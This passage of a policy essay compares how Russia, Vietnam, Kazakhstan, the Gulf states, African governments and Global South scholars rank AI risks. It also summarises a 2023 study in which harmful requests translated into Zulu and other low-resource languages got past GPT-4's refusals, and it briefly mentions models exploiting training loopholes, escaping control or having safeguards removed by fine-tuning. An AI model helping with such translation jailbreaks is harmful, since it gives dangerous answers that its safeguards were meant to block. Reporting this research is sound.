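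Putin's speeches go further than the law does on loss of control. At the Valdai discussion club on 1 October 2026, he claimed that AI had already made decisions based on its own judgement of what was expedient, in both civilian and military uses, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He also listed loss of control over technological processes among the possible routes to universal destruction, though he was speaking of technology in general, the news channel Moskva 24 reported. He suggested that AI might have acted differently from Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly dismissed a computer's warning of five American missiles (RTVI). The danger in this example is that AI would act on a false alarm, not that it would resist correction.

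At Valdai, he warned mainly of "digital totalitarianism", in which people use algorithms tuned to their own interests to make everyone alike. A critic could say the same of a state that tunes models to an official list of values. According to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026), in November he also wanted to define what AI agents may not do without human supervision. This still counts as a mention on the four-step scale.

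### Vietnam and Kazakhstan borrow from Brussels

Vietnam is ruled by a Communist party, as China is, but its AI law takes many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026). VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the National Assembly passed the law in December 2025 by 429 votes out of 434.

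Vietnam's AI law sorts systems into three tiers, according to the translation on the government's news portal (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). High-risk systems could significantly harm life, health, rights, national interests or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk. Providers classify their own systems and notify the science ministry of any that are high- or medium-risk. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before use. As in the EU, providers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic images, sound and video, and deployers must visibly label deepfakes.

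The political content duty is a short clause in the list of prohibited acts that forbids creating or spreading falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. Another clause forbids using AI for anything already illegal, which brings in the penal code's prison terms for "anti-state" information. Both clauses could have come from Vietnam's own Cybersecurity Law of 2018, so they are poor evidence of borrowing from China. The Vietnamese law also has no equivalent of China's question banks.

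Of the five countries, Vietnam imposes the most direct duty on human control. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and intervene, and nobody may disable or falsify these controls. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. These rules address the milder forms of loss of control, but none of the law's three risk tiers is specific to frontier models, and activities solely for defence, security and cryptography are exempt. *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (LuatVietnam, 2025) gives systems already in operation 12 to 18 months to comply, so enforcement has barely begun.

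Kazakhstan's AI law came into force on 18 January 2026. The EU act partly served as a basis for the draft, according to Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*, and the list of banned functions reflects this. The official translation, Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), prohibits systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities, score them by social behaviour or sort them by biometric data in order to discriminate. Unlike the EU's, the ban on social scoring has an exception for "cases provided for by the laws". The law also forbids AI systems to create and distribute any result that Kazakh law prohibits, which has no counterpart among the EU's bans. A separate article requires all output to be lawful. How far these rules control content depends on other laws, including the criminal ban on spreading knowingly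 false information. According to Legal 500, synthetic output must carry a warning as well as a machine-readable mark.

Kazakhstan's risk tiers, unlike the European ones they are modelled on, depend on what happens if a system is disrupted or stops. This suits a power grid or a government database, where failure is the main danger. But suppose a recruitment program runs perfectly and rejects most women. The EU would class it as high-risk because it is used to decide who gets a job. In Kazakhstan, its owner could argue for a low or medium tier because human staff would handle the applications if it broke down. A general article still forbids discrimination.

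A second Kazakh scale measures autonomy. Its top class covers systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, either by design or because it is technically impossible. This is close to a legal definition of loss of control, yet the law does not ban such systems and leaves the rules for them to other legislation. Another article requires owners and users to keep continuous control, according to their role. Legislators seem to have had in mind an automatic process meant to run without interruption, rather than a model that escapes its owner's control.

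Unlike Russia, Kazakhstan has used American AI suppliers, although President Tokayev attended Putin's AI conference in November. Researchers at Nazarbayev University built the national language model, KazLLM, on Meta's Llama, and in late 2025 the government arranged for OpenAI to supply ChatGPT to teachers. Vietnam's position is less clear because local companies such as FPT and Viettel develop models while many people use American services.

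### American partners and Gulf speech laws

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had no general AI law by the end of 2025. Their stated priorities come from voluntary documents in which they describe their own approach. The UAE's 2024 AI charter has twelve principles, and the first three cover stronger ties between people and machines, safety, and algorithmic bias. The AI ethics principles from the Saudi Data and AI Authority start with fairness and use four risk levels much like the EU's. From these texts alone, both governments' priorities would appear close to the EU's.

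The UAE and Saudi Arabia, however, restrict speech to protect political order. The UAE's cybercrime law of 2021 punishes false news and rumours with at least a year in prison, and at least two if they stir up public opinion against the authorities. In 2018 a UAE court had already sentenced the activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years, largely over his posts online. Saudi Arabia's cybercrime law allows up to five years for material that harms public order or religious values. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for posts on social media and YouTube, and judges later reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison. The UAE has also applied such limits to AI. In September 2025 its media regulator warned that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval broke its content standards.

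Neither the Emirati nor the Saudi government treats American models as a threat to be kept out. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. OpenAI and its partners are building a large data centre with G42, and an Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. Saudi Arabia founded its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025 and immediately announced deals with Nvidia and AMD. The advanced chips for these projects need American export licences, so Washington could cut off the supply, much like the "button" that Putin fears. Gulf rulers have accepted that dependence in return for a place among the industry's leaders.

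Gulf governments have also hedged their reliance on imported models with open models of their own, such as the UAE's Falcon and the Saudi Arabic model ALLaM. The Saudi company Humain has advertised its chatbot as fluent in Islamic culture and values, making a commercial version of Putin's argument without claiming that foreign models are dangerous. Gulf governments can be calmer about imported models partly because they punish the person who publishes an answer, whichever model generated it.

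Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions problems of controlling AI, but Russia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan did not. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 went further in 2025 with a voluntary safety framework that covers the risk of its models helping people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The framework binds only G42, but it carries more weight than an ordinary company policy because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

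### How far the label fits

For Vietnam and Kazakhstan, the first-named risk in the table is the harm listed first in each country's legal definition of high risk. Russia's law has no risk tiers, and the entries for the two Gulf states are based on how their governments describe themselves.

| Country | First-named risk | Binding content duty | Mention of catastrophic risk | Main supplier of models |
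|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Technological dependence | Values test from March 2027 for sovereign and national models; general speech laws | In Putin's speeches | Russian companies, mostly building on Qwen |
| Vietnam | Harm to life and health | Ban on falsified content that endangers security or public order; labels | None in the risk tiers, but human control is compulsory for high-risk systems | Unclear; American services and local models |
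| Kazakhstan | Social or man-made emergency | All output must be lawful; labels | Emergencies, and a class of systems that people cannot correct | American, including the base of KazLLM |
| UAE | Safety, then bias (self-description) | Cybercrime and media laws | Bletchley Declaration; G42's voluntary framework | American partners, with Falcon |
| Saudi Arabia | Unfairness (self-description) | Cybercrime law | Bletchley Declaration | American partners, with ALLaM |

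"Order first" describes China's AI policy well and Russia's in part. It fits Vietnam and Kazakhstan poorly, since their content clauses are brief additions to laws modelled on the EU's, and it obscures the Gulf states' main aim, which is to become indispensable to the AI industry. Order does come first when measured by enforcement, the last step of the scale: all five states have imprisoned people for what they published, while none is known to have stopped a model because people might lose control of it. But those prosecutions mostly concern posts that people wrote themselves, under laws older than the chatbots. They show how these governments rank dissent among threats in general, and are weaker evidence of what they fear from AI in particular.

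Russia may move closer to China's approach. If its government makes sovereign or national models compulsory only in state information systems, the values test will remain a condition of doing business with the state. If it extends the requirement to banks, schools and consumer services, a model that failed the test would lose most of its Russian market, and the test would differ little from a Chinese licence. ČT24 reports that Putin also wants devices to come with Russian AI apps already installed, which he presents as a matter of user choice.

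## The case for putting present harms and dependence first

Many scholars and campaigners in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific share Putin's worry about dependence on foreign AI, but they usually speak for people with little protection from companies or from their own governments. They argue that AI systems built elsewhere already harm people in their countries, and that these people can rarely get redress and have little say over which risks researchers study. If so, a ranking that puts superintelligence first partly reflects the circumstances of the people who drew it up. People with reliable electricity, working courts and formal jobs face fewer present dangers, so they can give more attention to future ones.

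### Who defines AI safety

Much of this argument draws on decolonial theory, which studies how the inequalities of colonial rule continue after independence. *Decolonial AI*, a 2020 paper by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, applied the theory to AI. One of its examples was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its methods in elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weak. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside a leading AI company.

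Singh and Vale apply a similar argument to existential risk in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. They write that the danger of an event depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as on the event itself. On this view, AI already poses existential dangers to some populations through autonomous weapons, the loss of outsourced work, and mining and electronic waste. They also draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is flawed beyond repair. Singh and Vale think this should include a future in which humanity avoids a hostile superintelligence but accepts ecological collapse and widespread misery in poor countries.

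They are right about vulnerability, but they stretch the word "existential" a long way. Losing call-centre jobs can ruin families and set back an economy, but a country can recover from it, which is not true of extinction. Their military evidence is also mixed. Many of the civilian deaths they cite came from drones that people controlled remotely. Their main example of an autonomous weapon, from a 2021 UN report on Libya, is a Turkish-made drone, and the report left unclear whether it had killed anyone without a human order. However, their claim about priorities does not depend on calling these harms existential. Research money is limited, and people in rich countries mostly decide which problems it goes to.

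A House of Lords committee wanted policymakers to concentrate on cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Replacing extinction with near-term risks like these would not satisfy every critic. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that a focus on immediate harms also fails to adequately describe what AI could do in the Global South. It accuses wealthy people in the North of trying to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

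*A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) introduced a project at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on what AI safety should mean for the "Global Majority". Okolo argues that Western definitions often favour abstract future scenarios over harms that already affect marginalised people. She also objects that developers measure AI's ability with American tests such as the bar exam, and would add the West African school-leaving exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

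The project's contributors did not agree on a definition, as the transcript of Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a webinar, makes clear. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke about Oceania, said the AI safety movement had failed because it chased undefined futures while data centres drained water and power. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a broad definition that included cultural identity, economic resilience and control over local data. Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America had no clear definition and that Spanish lacked even a perfect translation. (*Seguridad*, like *anquan*, covers both safety and security.)

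Two other speakers held views closer to those of the AI safety community. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, defined the field as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow. Jam Kraprayoon, who studies AI and national security, focused on cybercrime in Southeast Asia. He said policymakers there seemed to worry mainly about missing out on AI.

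*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks, which helps to sort out these positions. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its evaluators or help someone build a weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses a system in a particular society. For instance, a credit-scoring program may shut informal workers out of finance, or an automated welfare system may offer no appeal. A model can pass every test for model risks and still cause these harms.

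Orembo accepts that model risks deserve serious attention. She objects that international safety work measures them but largely overlooks other risks, and that its remedies depend on institutions many countries lack. A transparency report, for example, protects people only if journalists read it, a regulator investigates and a court can order a remedy.

### How the harm happens

Language is an example of a deployment risk, because the same model can be fairly safe in English and unsafe in other languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Orembo mentions machines that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", which could kill a patient who follows the instructions. The UN panel also found that models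 produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English.

Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University measured this gap in 2023 in GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They translated 520 harmful English requests with Google Translate, sent them to the model and translated its replies back. In English, fewer than 1 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. The rate was 53 per cent in Zulu, 43 per cent in Scots Gaelic, 29 per cent in Hmong and 16 per cent in Guarani. An attacker who tried several such languages would have succeeded with 79 per cent of the requests. This is probably because developers used mainly English examples to train the model to refuse, and that training carried over to Zulu less well than the model's general ability to answer questions.

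GPT-4 is long out of date, and developers have since done more safety training in other languages, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. But the UN panel still described the gap in July 2026, and it should worry both sides of the debate, because Zulu speakers get less protection from dangerous answers and a criminal anywhere can use a free translation tool to write in Zulu.

Safety filters also depend on low-paid work in some of the countries where they protect people least. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers at the contractor Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and self-harm. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. The four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Such workers do have some legal protection. In September 2024, Kenya's Court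 of Appeal allowed former Facebook moderators who had worked for the same contractor to sue Meta in Kenya.

Surveillance systems differ because the customer is often the government of the country where the harm occurs. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 75 countries that used AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Ugandan police acknowledged in 2020 that they had used Huawei cameras with facial recognition to find suspects after protests over the arrest of an opposition candidate. Okolo calls for more transparency about whether Chinese AI exports fit local values and privacy rules. These sales don't fit the claim that the Global North harms the Global South, since the seller was often Chinese and the buyer wanted the product.

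The evidence on outsourced work is weaker. Singh and Vale cite a 2021 press report that bots handled less than 10 per cent of some call-centre work before the pandemic and almost 25 per cent afterwards. They expected chatbots to leave many people in places such as the Philippines without an income. But the Philippine industry association's count of outsourcing workers rose from about 1.3 million in 2020 to 1.8 million in 2024. The predicted mass job losses had not happened by then, although there could have been fewer openings for beginners even as the total grew, and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

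Good data from the countries most at risk would help, but the UN panel notes that economic studies of AI are biased towards advanced economies. It cites a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark, but neither country's economy depends on call-centre work for foreign customers.

### Dependence on foreign models and computing power

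In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations panel. Three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, and 15 per cent was in China. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. This reliance also gives suppliers some coercive power, since they can threaten to withdraw.

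Open-weight models ease part of the problem, as they do in Russia. A Kenyan hospital that runs one on its own computers can also keep its patients' records in the country. But Chege points out that foreign developers still decide which parts of a model to release, and could release less as governments come to treat AI as a security matter. Poor electricity supply also limits what people can do with a free model. In 2022 only 51.5 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity, according to Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries*, and countries in the region average 87 blackouts a year.

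At the Brookings webinar, Ramlal argued that countries need "digital compute security", by analogy with energy security, so that they do not depend entirely on others for computing power. Kereopa-Yorke argued that people increasingly learn about the world through generative AI, so he calls it "cognitive infrastructure" and considers it dangerous to leave under foreign control. This is close to Putin's argument about values, although Kereopa-Yorke wants communities rather than the state to decide.

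Kraprayoon doubted that every country should build its own data centre. Chips improve so fast that a data centre may be obsolete by the time it opens, and Nvidia, which encourages governments to build them, sells the chips. He suggested an arrangement more like the one for mRNA vaccines, which a few countries developed and many eventually received. Ramlal replied that few governments would let another country process their sensitive data.

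The vaccine comparison may support Ramlal's argument more than Kraprayoon's. African countries waited months for doses in 2021 while richer countries vaccinated most of their adults, and Kraprayoon conceded that distribution could have been faster and fairer. A poor country that relied on access to foreign AI might face the same delay in an emergency. Still, Kraprayoon's point about cost holds for small states, which could spend heavily on computing power and still depend on imported chips.

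### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics go further and say that warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from harms like these. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial described stories about existential risk as fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Such stories could lead the public to worry less about present harms, or lead institutions to move money and staff away from them.

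Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated ability, likelihood and impact.

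The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, participants who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

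One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such effect, but it included no Britons, so it does not rule out an effect among the British half of the second sample.

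These experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, at least for Americans who read a few headlines and answer questions straight afterwards. They included no participants from the Global South, and they did not test the effect of years of news coverage or the effect on institutions. A person can become more worried about both extinction and discrimination, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the results do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have created a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

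Orembo's account of the government institutes that test frontier models supports the institutional version of the argument. The institutes test whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, deceive people or act autonomously, and they seldom test in African languages or settings. But this does not prove that they would have studied credit scoring in Nairobi if nobody had mentioned extinction, because governments might not have founded them at all without that fear. Evidence from European policy is also mixed. Britain's institute excluded bias from its work when ministers turned towards national security and crime, while the EU addressed both discrimination and loss of control in the same law. Settling the question would require comparing grants and regulators' staffing before and after 2023.

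Present and future dangers may also compete less than either side assumes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does can magnify other existential risks. For example, a government that has lost public trust through AI-generated disinformation would probably handle a severe pandemic badly. If so, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to fund work on disinformation.

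### Six reasons to care about highly capable AI

Some researchers who work on the Global South think its governments should pay more attention to advanced AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper. Abungu and colleagues define "highly capable AI" as systems that perform economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that these systems would do particular damage where institutions are weak, and give six reasons.

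Their economic reason builds on the worry about call centres. Many poor countries have tried to grow by offering cheap labour, first in factories and more recently in offices. If AI and robots become cheaper than these workers, companies will move the work back to their own countries, and most of the profits will go to the countries that own the models. A country that loses its call centres today can train people for other services, but that would not help if AI could do those too.

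Armed conflict is the second reason. Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, and autonomous weapons would let small forces attack on a larger scale with less risk to their own fighters. Abungu and colleagues reject sceptics' objection that militias lack the money and expertise for such weapons. They argue that foreign powers already arm militias, as several governments have allegedly done with drones in Sudan, and that smuggling and falling prices will make the weapons easier to obtain.

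They also fear more durable dictatorships. An autocrat depends on police officers and soldiers, who sometimes turn against their leader or refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems under the autocrat's control would do neither, and could watch dissidents continuously at low cost. Courts, data protection laws and independent organisations could limit this power, but in many of these countries they are weak, underfunded or corrupt. This argument has the strongest support from present events, because governments such as Uganda's already use AI for surveillance.

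The argument that people in the Global South are more vulnerable to manipulation is more speculative. Surveys find more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer countries, and adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66 per cent in 2020, compared with 89 per cent worldwide. Abungu and colleagues infer that people in these places would be easier to manipulate. But people who say they trust AI are not necessarily gullible, and the education research the paper cites concerns false scientific claims rather than conversations with persuasive AI. People with little schooling may also use chatbots less.

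Abungu and colleagues' fifth reason is cultural subordination. Developers train models mostly on Western text and then adjust them to the judgements of human raters or to written principles, which also carry cultural assumptions. If businesses and governments everywhere adopt these models, people may gradually absorb the models' values. Abungu and colleagues doubt that local retraining would help much, because they think it is very hard to change what a model has learned to treat as wrong. The UN panel found that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models by further training, which suggests that these models are easier to change than Abungu and colleagues think. A group with enough text and computing power could probably change other judgements too, though many language communities have neither.

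The last reason Abungu and colleagues give is the risk that people lose control of AI and die in very large numbers, which Christiano and Amodei put first. They add that this would be unjust to people in the Global South, who would die from a technology that others built and mainly profited from. They also observe that many ethnic communities there have traditions of care for future generations, so concern about extinction need not come from the West.

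Only this sixth reason depends on loss of control. The other five concern larger versions of harms that Singh and Vale, Okolo or Orembo already describe, and most of those harms could occur while people remain in full control of AI systems. A government could therefore accept nearly all of the paper and still not rank loss of control first.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that national regulation can do much, because people can get round a block on foreign software and the relevant data centres may be abroad. They want governments to form coalitions and press AI companies while the systems are still in development. They also claimed that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. This was probably too strong, since Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. Meta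 had to change its practices before the authority lifted the ban.

### Weak oversight as a route to catastrophe

African writers on AI safety often treat weak institutions as part of the danger. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) says that poor cybersecurity, data literacy and governance make people on the continent more exposed to harm. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* warns that human extinction could come long before AI's promised benefits, and calls for international oversight of AI development.

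*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) divides a risk into a hazard, which is the source of danger, a vulnerability that lets it do damage, and people's exposure to it. The paper's example is the World Health Organization's malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s. The hazard was similar everywhere, but the campaign used much the same strategy in countries with very different health systems. It eliminated the disease in many regions but failed in much of Africa.

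A test of an AI model in California has a similar weakness, because it measures the hazard under Californian conditions. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. If a clinic's safety plan requires a doctor to check the system's advice, that safeguard is lost when the connection drops or there is no doctor, even though the model behaves exactly as it did in the test. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend designs that stay safe without constant human supervision.

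They give a darker example for countries in conflict. Someone could use a model to write incitement tailored to local ethnic divisions and spread it by radio, text message or word of mouth, so even people who have never been online could be harmed. A weak state might be unable to prevent the attack or stop the violence that followed. Such harm can also cross borders. Kraprayoon pointed out that scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia, where the police have little control or little interest, already cost Americans billions of dollars a year. A biological weapon developed in a badly policed region would spread further.

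Ireri and colleagues also want a different threshold for a severe risk. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues keep the death toll but replace the dollar figure with 5 per cent of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), because a loss that Britain could absorb might bankrupt Kenya.

| Country | Annual GDP | 5 per cent threshold | A $200 billion loss compared with GDP |
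|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | About 150% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | More than 240 times |

For Britain, this rule gives a threshold close to the one the companies already use. But an AI failure that cost Kenya $10 billion would count as severe under the rule, even though it would fall far below the companies' threshold. The change keeps the safety community's method of looking for extreme outcomes, but includes outcomes that are extreme for a small economy.

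It does not resolve Orembo's objection, however. Ireri and colleagues count only sudden harm that would not have happened without frontier AI. They class 1,000 deaths over a decade as a social effect that needs other methods. Orembo cares most about "slow violence", such as a lending system that keeps informal workers poor year after year, which their definition would probably never cover. They and Orembo agree that tests should cover African languages and conditions, but they disagree about what the tests should look for.

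In their view, misalignment itself is the same problem everywhere. Developers in Africa use the same mathematics and model designs as everyone else, so a model that exploits loopholes in its training score will do so in Lagos as well as in London. African conditions differ from those in the model's training, so they are more likely to reveal such a fault than to create it. An African government can reduce the damage with backup power, local tests and a right of appeal, but it cannot correct the training of a model that a company in California or Hangzhou controls.

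## What governments in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia have set down

Governments in these regions have mostly written strategies and laws about what they can change at home, such as electricity supply, data centres, schools and the use of AI in public services. Many scholars from the Global South put present harms first, but their governments more often worry that their countries will gain little from AI while others get richer. This worry is clearer in the measures they choose than in their lists of risks.

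### The African Union and the Kigali declaration

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. The strategy lists environmental risks first, including data centres' use of fresh water for cooling. It then lists bias and loss of privacy, followed by wider gaps between men and women, lost jobs and unequal access to AI. The last group, "risks to African values", covers disinformation, election manipulation, foreign influence on national sovereignty and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

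As with the Chinese lists, the order doesn't reliably show priorities. Eight of the strategy's fifteen areas of action aim to spread AI, build the means to develop it or attract investment, while only four deal mainly with regulation, ethics, technical safety standards or the reliability of information.

The AU does not include loss of control or extinction among the main risks. A chapter on safety and security defines a safe and secure system mostly as one that keeps intruders out and does not leak data, which Zhao would call security. The chapter's list of threats from generative AI, such as cyberattacks and damage to political systems, comes from an annex to a British government paper on frontier AI. The main British paper also discussed loss of control, but the AU's list includes only the nearer threats.

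Two other passages come closer to catastrophic risk. In one, the drafters warn that military AI could wrongly predict a conflict and lead each side to escalate in response to the other. In the other, they propose a regional ethics board to review research groups' applications to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. American federal law has no such general review, but an African board would oversee few frontier developers because hardly any operate on the continent.

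The AI strategy of the African Union (AU) does not bind member states. The OECD's policy database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), gives 2025 to 2030 as the proposed period for carrying it out. The AU's main binding text in this area is the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which took nine years to enter into force and applies only to states that have ratified it.

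Fifty-two African states signed a declaration in Kigali in April 2025, together with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. The text, reprinted in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits them to train specialists, share data, build regional data centres and set up a $60 billion fund. The full amount would be less than a tenth of what four American firms planned to invest in 2026 alone. The host, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, said that Africa "can't afford to be left behind" (Focus Gaming News' *President Kagame tells Africa to embrace AI at global AI summit* (2025)).

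The signatories also call for safeguards against harm and endorse an African scientific panel to study AI's risks and opportunities. They refer to the results of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits but make no commitment on catastrophic risk.

### How Kenya set aside its AI bill

Kenya's government tried to go further than these continental texts with its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), which aims to make the country Africa's leading centre for AI models. The introduction mentions automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance as misuses to guard against. The strategy's three main pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation.

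In April 2026 the Senate began to consider a bill that addressed present harms much more directly. It would have created an AI commissioner and four risk tiers, with stricter rules for systems used in areas such as health, agriculture, finance and employment. People refused a loan or a job by a program could have asked for a human to review the decision, as *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes* (2026) explains. This would have partly addressed Orembo's complaint that people harmed by automated systems often have no way to appeal.

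In *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, Orembo (2026) nevertheless criticised the bill for making it a crime to create or distribute deepfakes, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 5 million shillings, though Orembo accepted that deepfakes were a real danger before the 2027 election. The bill covered deepfakes intended to deceive, defame or incite violence, and a politician could easily accuse a satirist of the first two. Orembo also thought the bill risked getting ahead of the national policy it should have followed.

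A Kenyan Senate committee rejected an AI bill in October, partly because it feared that harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. In December, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported that the committee advised waiting for a national policy. The bill would have given people new rights against automated decisions. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 still restricts decisions made entirely by machines.

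Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy published a draft AI policy in July 2026. Its *Call for Comments* (2026) lists the policy's aims as innovation, infrastructure, skills, sustainable development, economic resilience and "strategic autonomy". Issaias and Khaoma (2026), two lawyers at Bowmans, point out in *Kenya's AI Governance Framework Continues to Take Shape* that the policy would cover foreign providers whose systems have direct and foreseeable effects in Kenya, even if they never targeted the Kenyan market. Critical systems would have to run on computers inside the country. The draft creates no legal duties by itself, and Kenya may find it hard to enforce any that follow against a company with no office or assets there.

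### Why governments fear missing out most

The African Union attributes the slow spread of AI in Africa to shortages of computing power, data and skills. In 2023 about 40 per cent of Africans used the internet, twice the share in 2015. Few African countries have computers powerful enough to train large models, and developers with AI skills are in demand abroad.

These shortages make each other worse. A chatbot trained on little Hausa text works badly in Hausa, so fewer people use it and its maker has less reason to improve it. A university without computing power loses its AI researchers, and a new data centre is of limited use without people who can run large models. A government therefore has to work on several problems at once, which is why strategies from quite different countries list similar investments.

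People can also die from the lack of a technology. Suppose a program could help nurses in rural clinics detect tuberculosis earlier, but the clinics have no reliable electricity or the program does not work in the local language. Some patients would die who could have lived, but a database of AI incidents would not record their deaths because no AI system malfunctioned. A health minister who counts those deaths has good reason to see delay as dangerous. The safety community also reasons from expected loss, but it seldom counts such losses.

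Nobody knows how large the missed benefits are, which weakens this argument. The AU concedes that the effects of AI on jobs and well-being in Africa are poorly understood. Many of the profits could also go to foreign owners, as Abungu and colleagues fear, and a government can use the promise of growth to excuse weak protection for workers or patients. Estimates of the missed benefits may be as uncertain as estimates of extinction risk, although governments will be able to check them much sooner.

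Governments may keep quiet about losing control of AI because they can do little about it, so their silence is weak evidence that they consider the danger unreal. A country needs computers and specialists to test dangerous models as well as to build useful ones, so some investments serve both aims.

### Brazil's tiers of rights

Brazil's government also worries about falling behind, and in 2024 it announced an AI investment plan of about 23 billion reais, or roughly $4 billion. The country's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is based on individual rights instead. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

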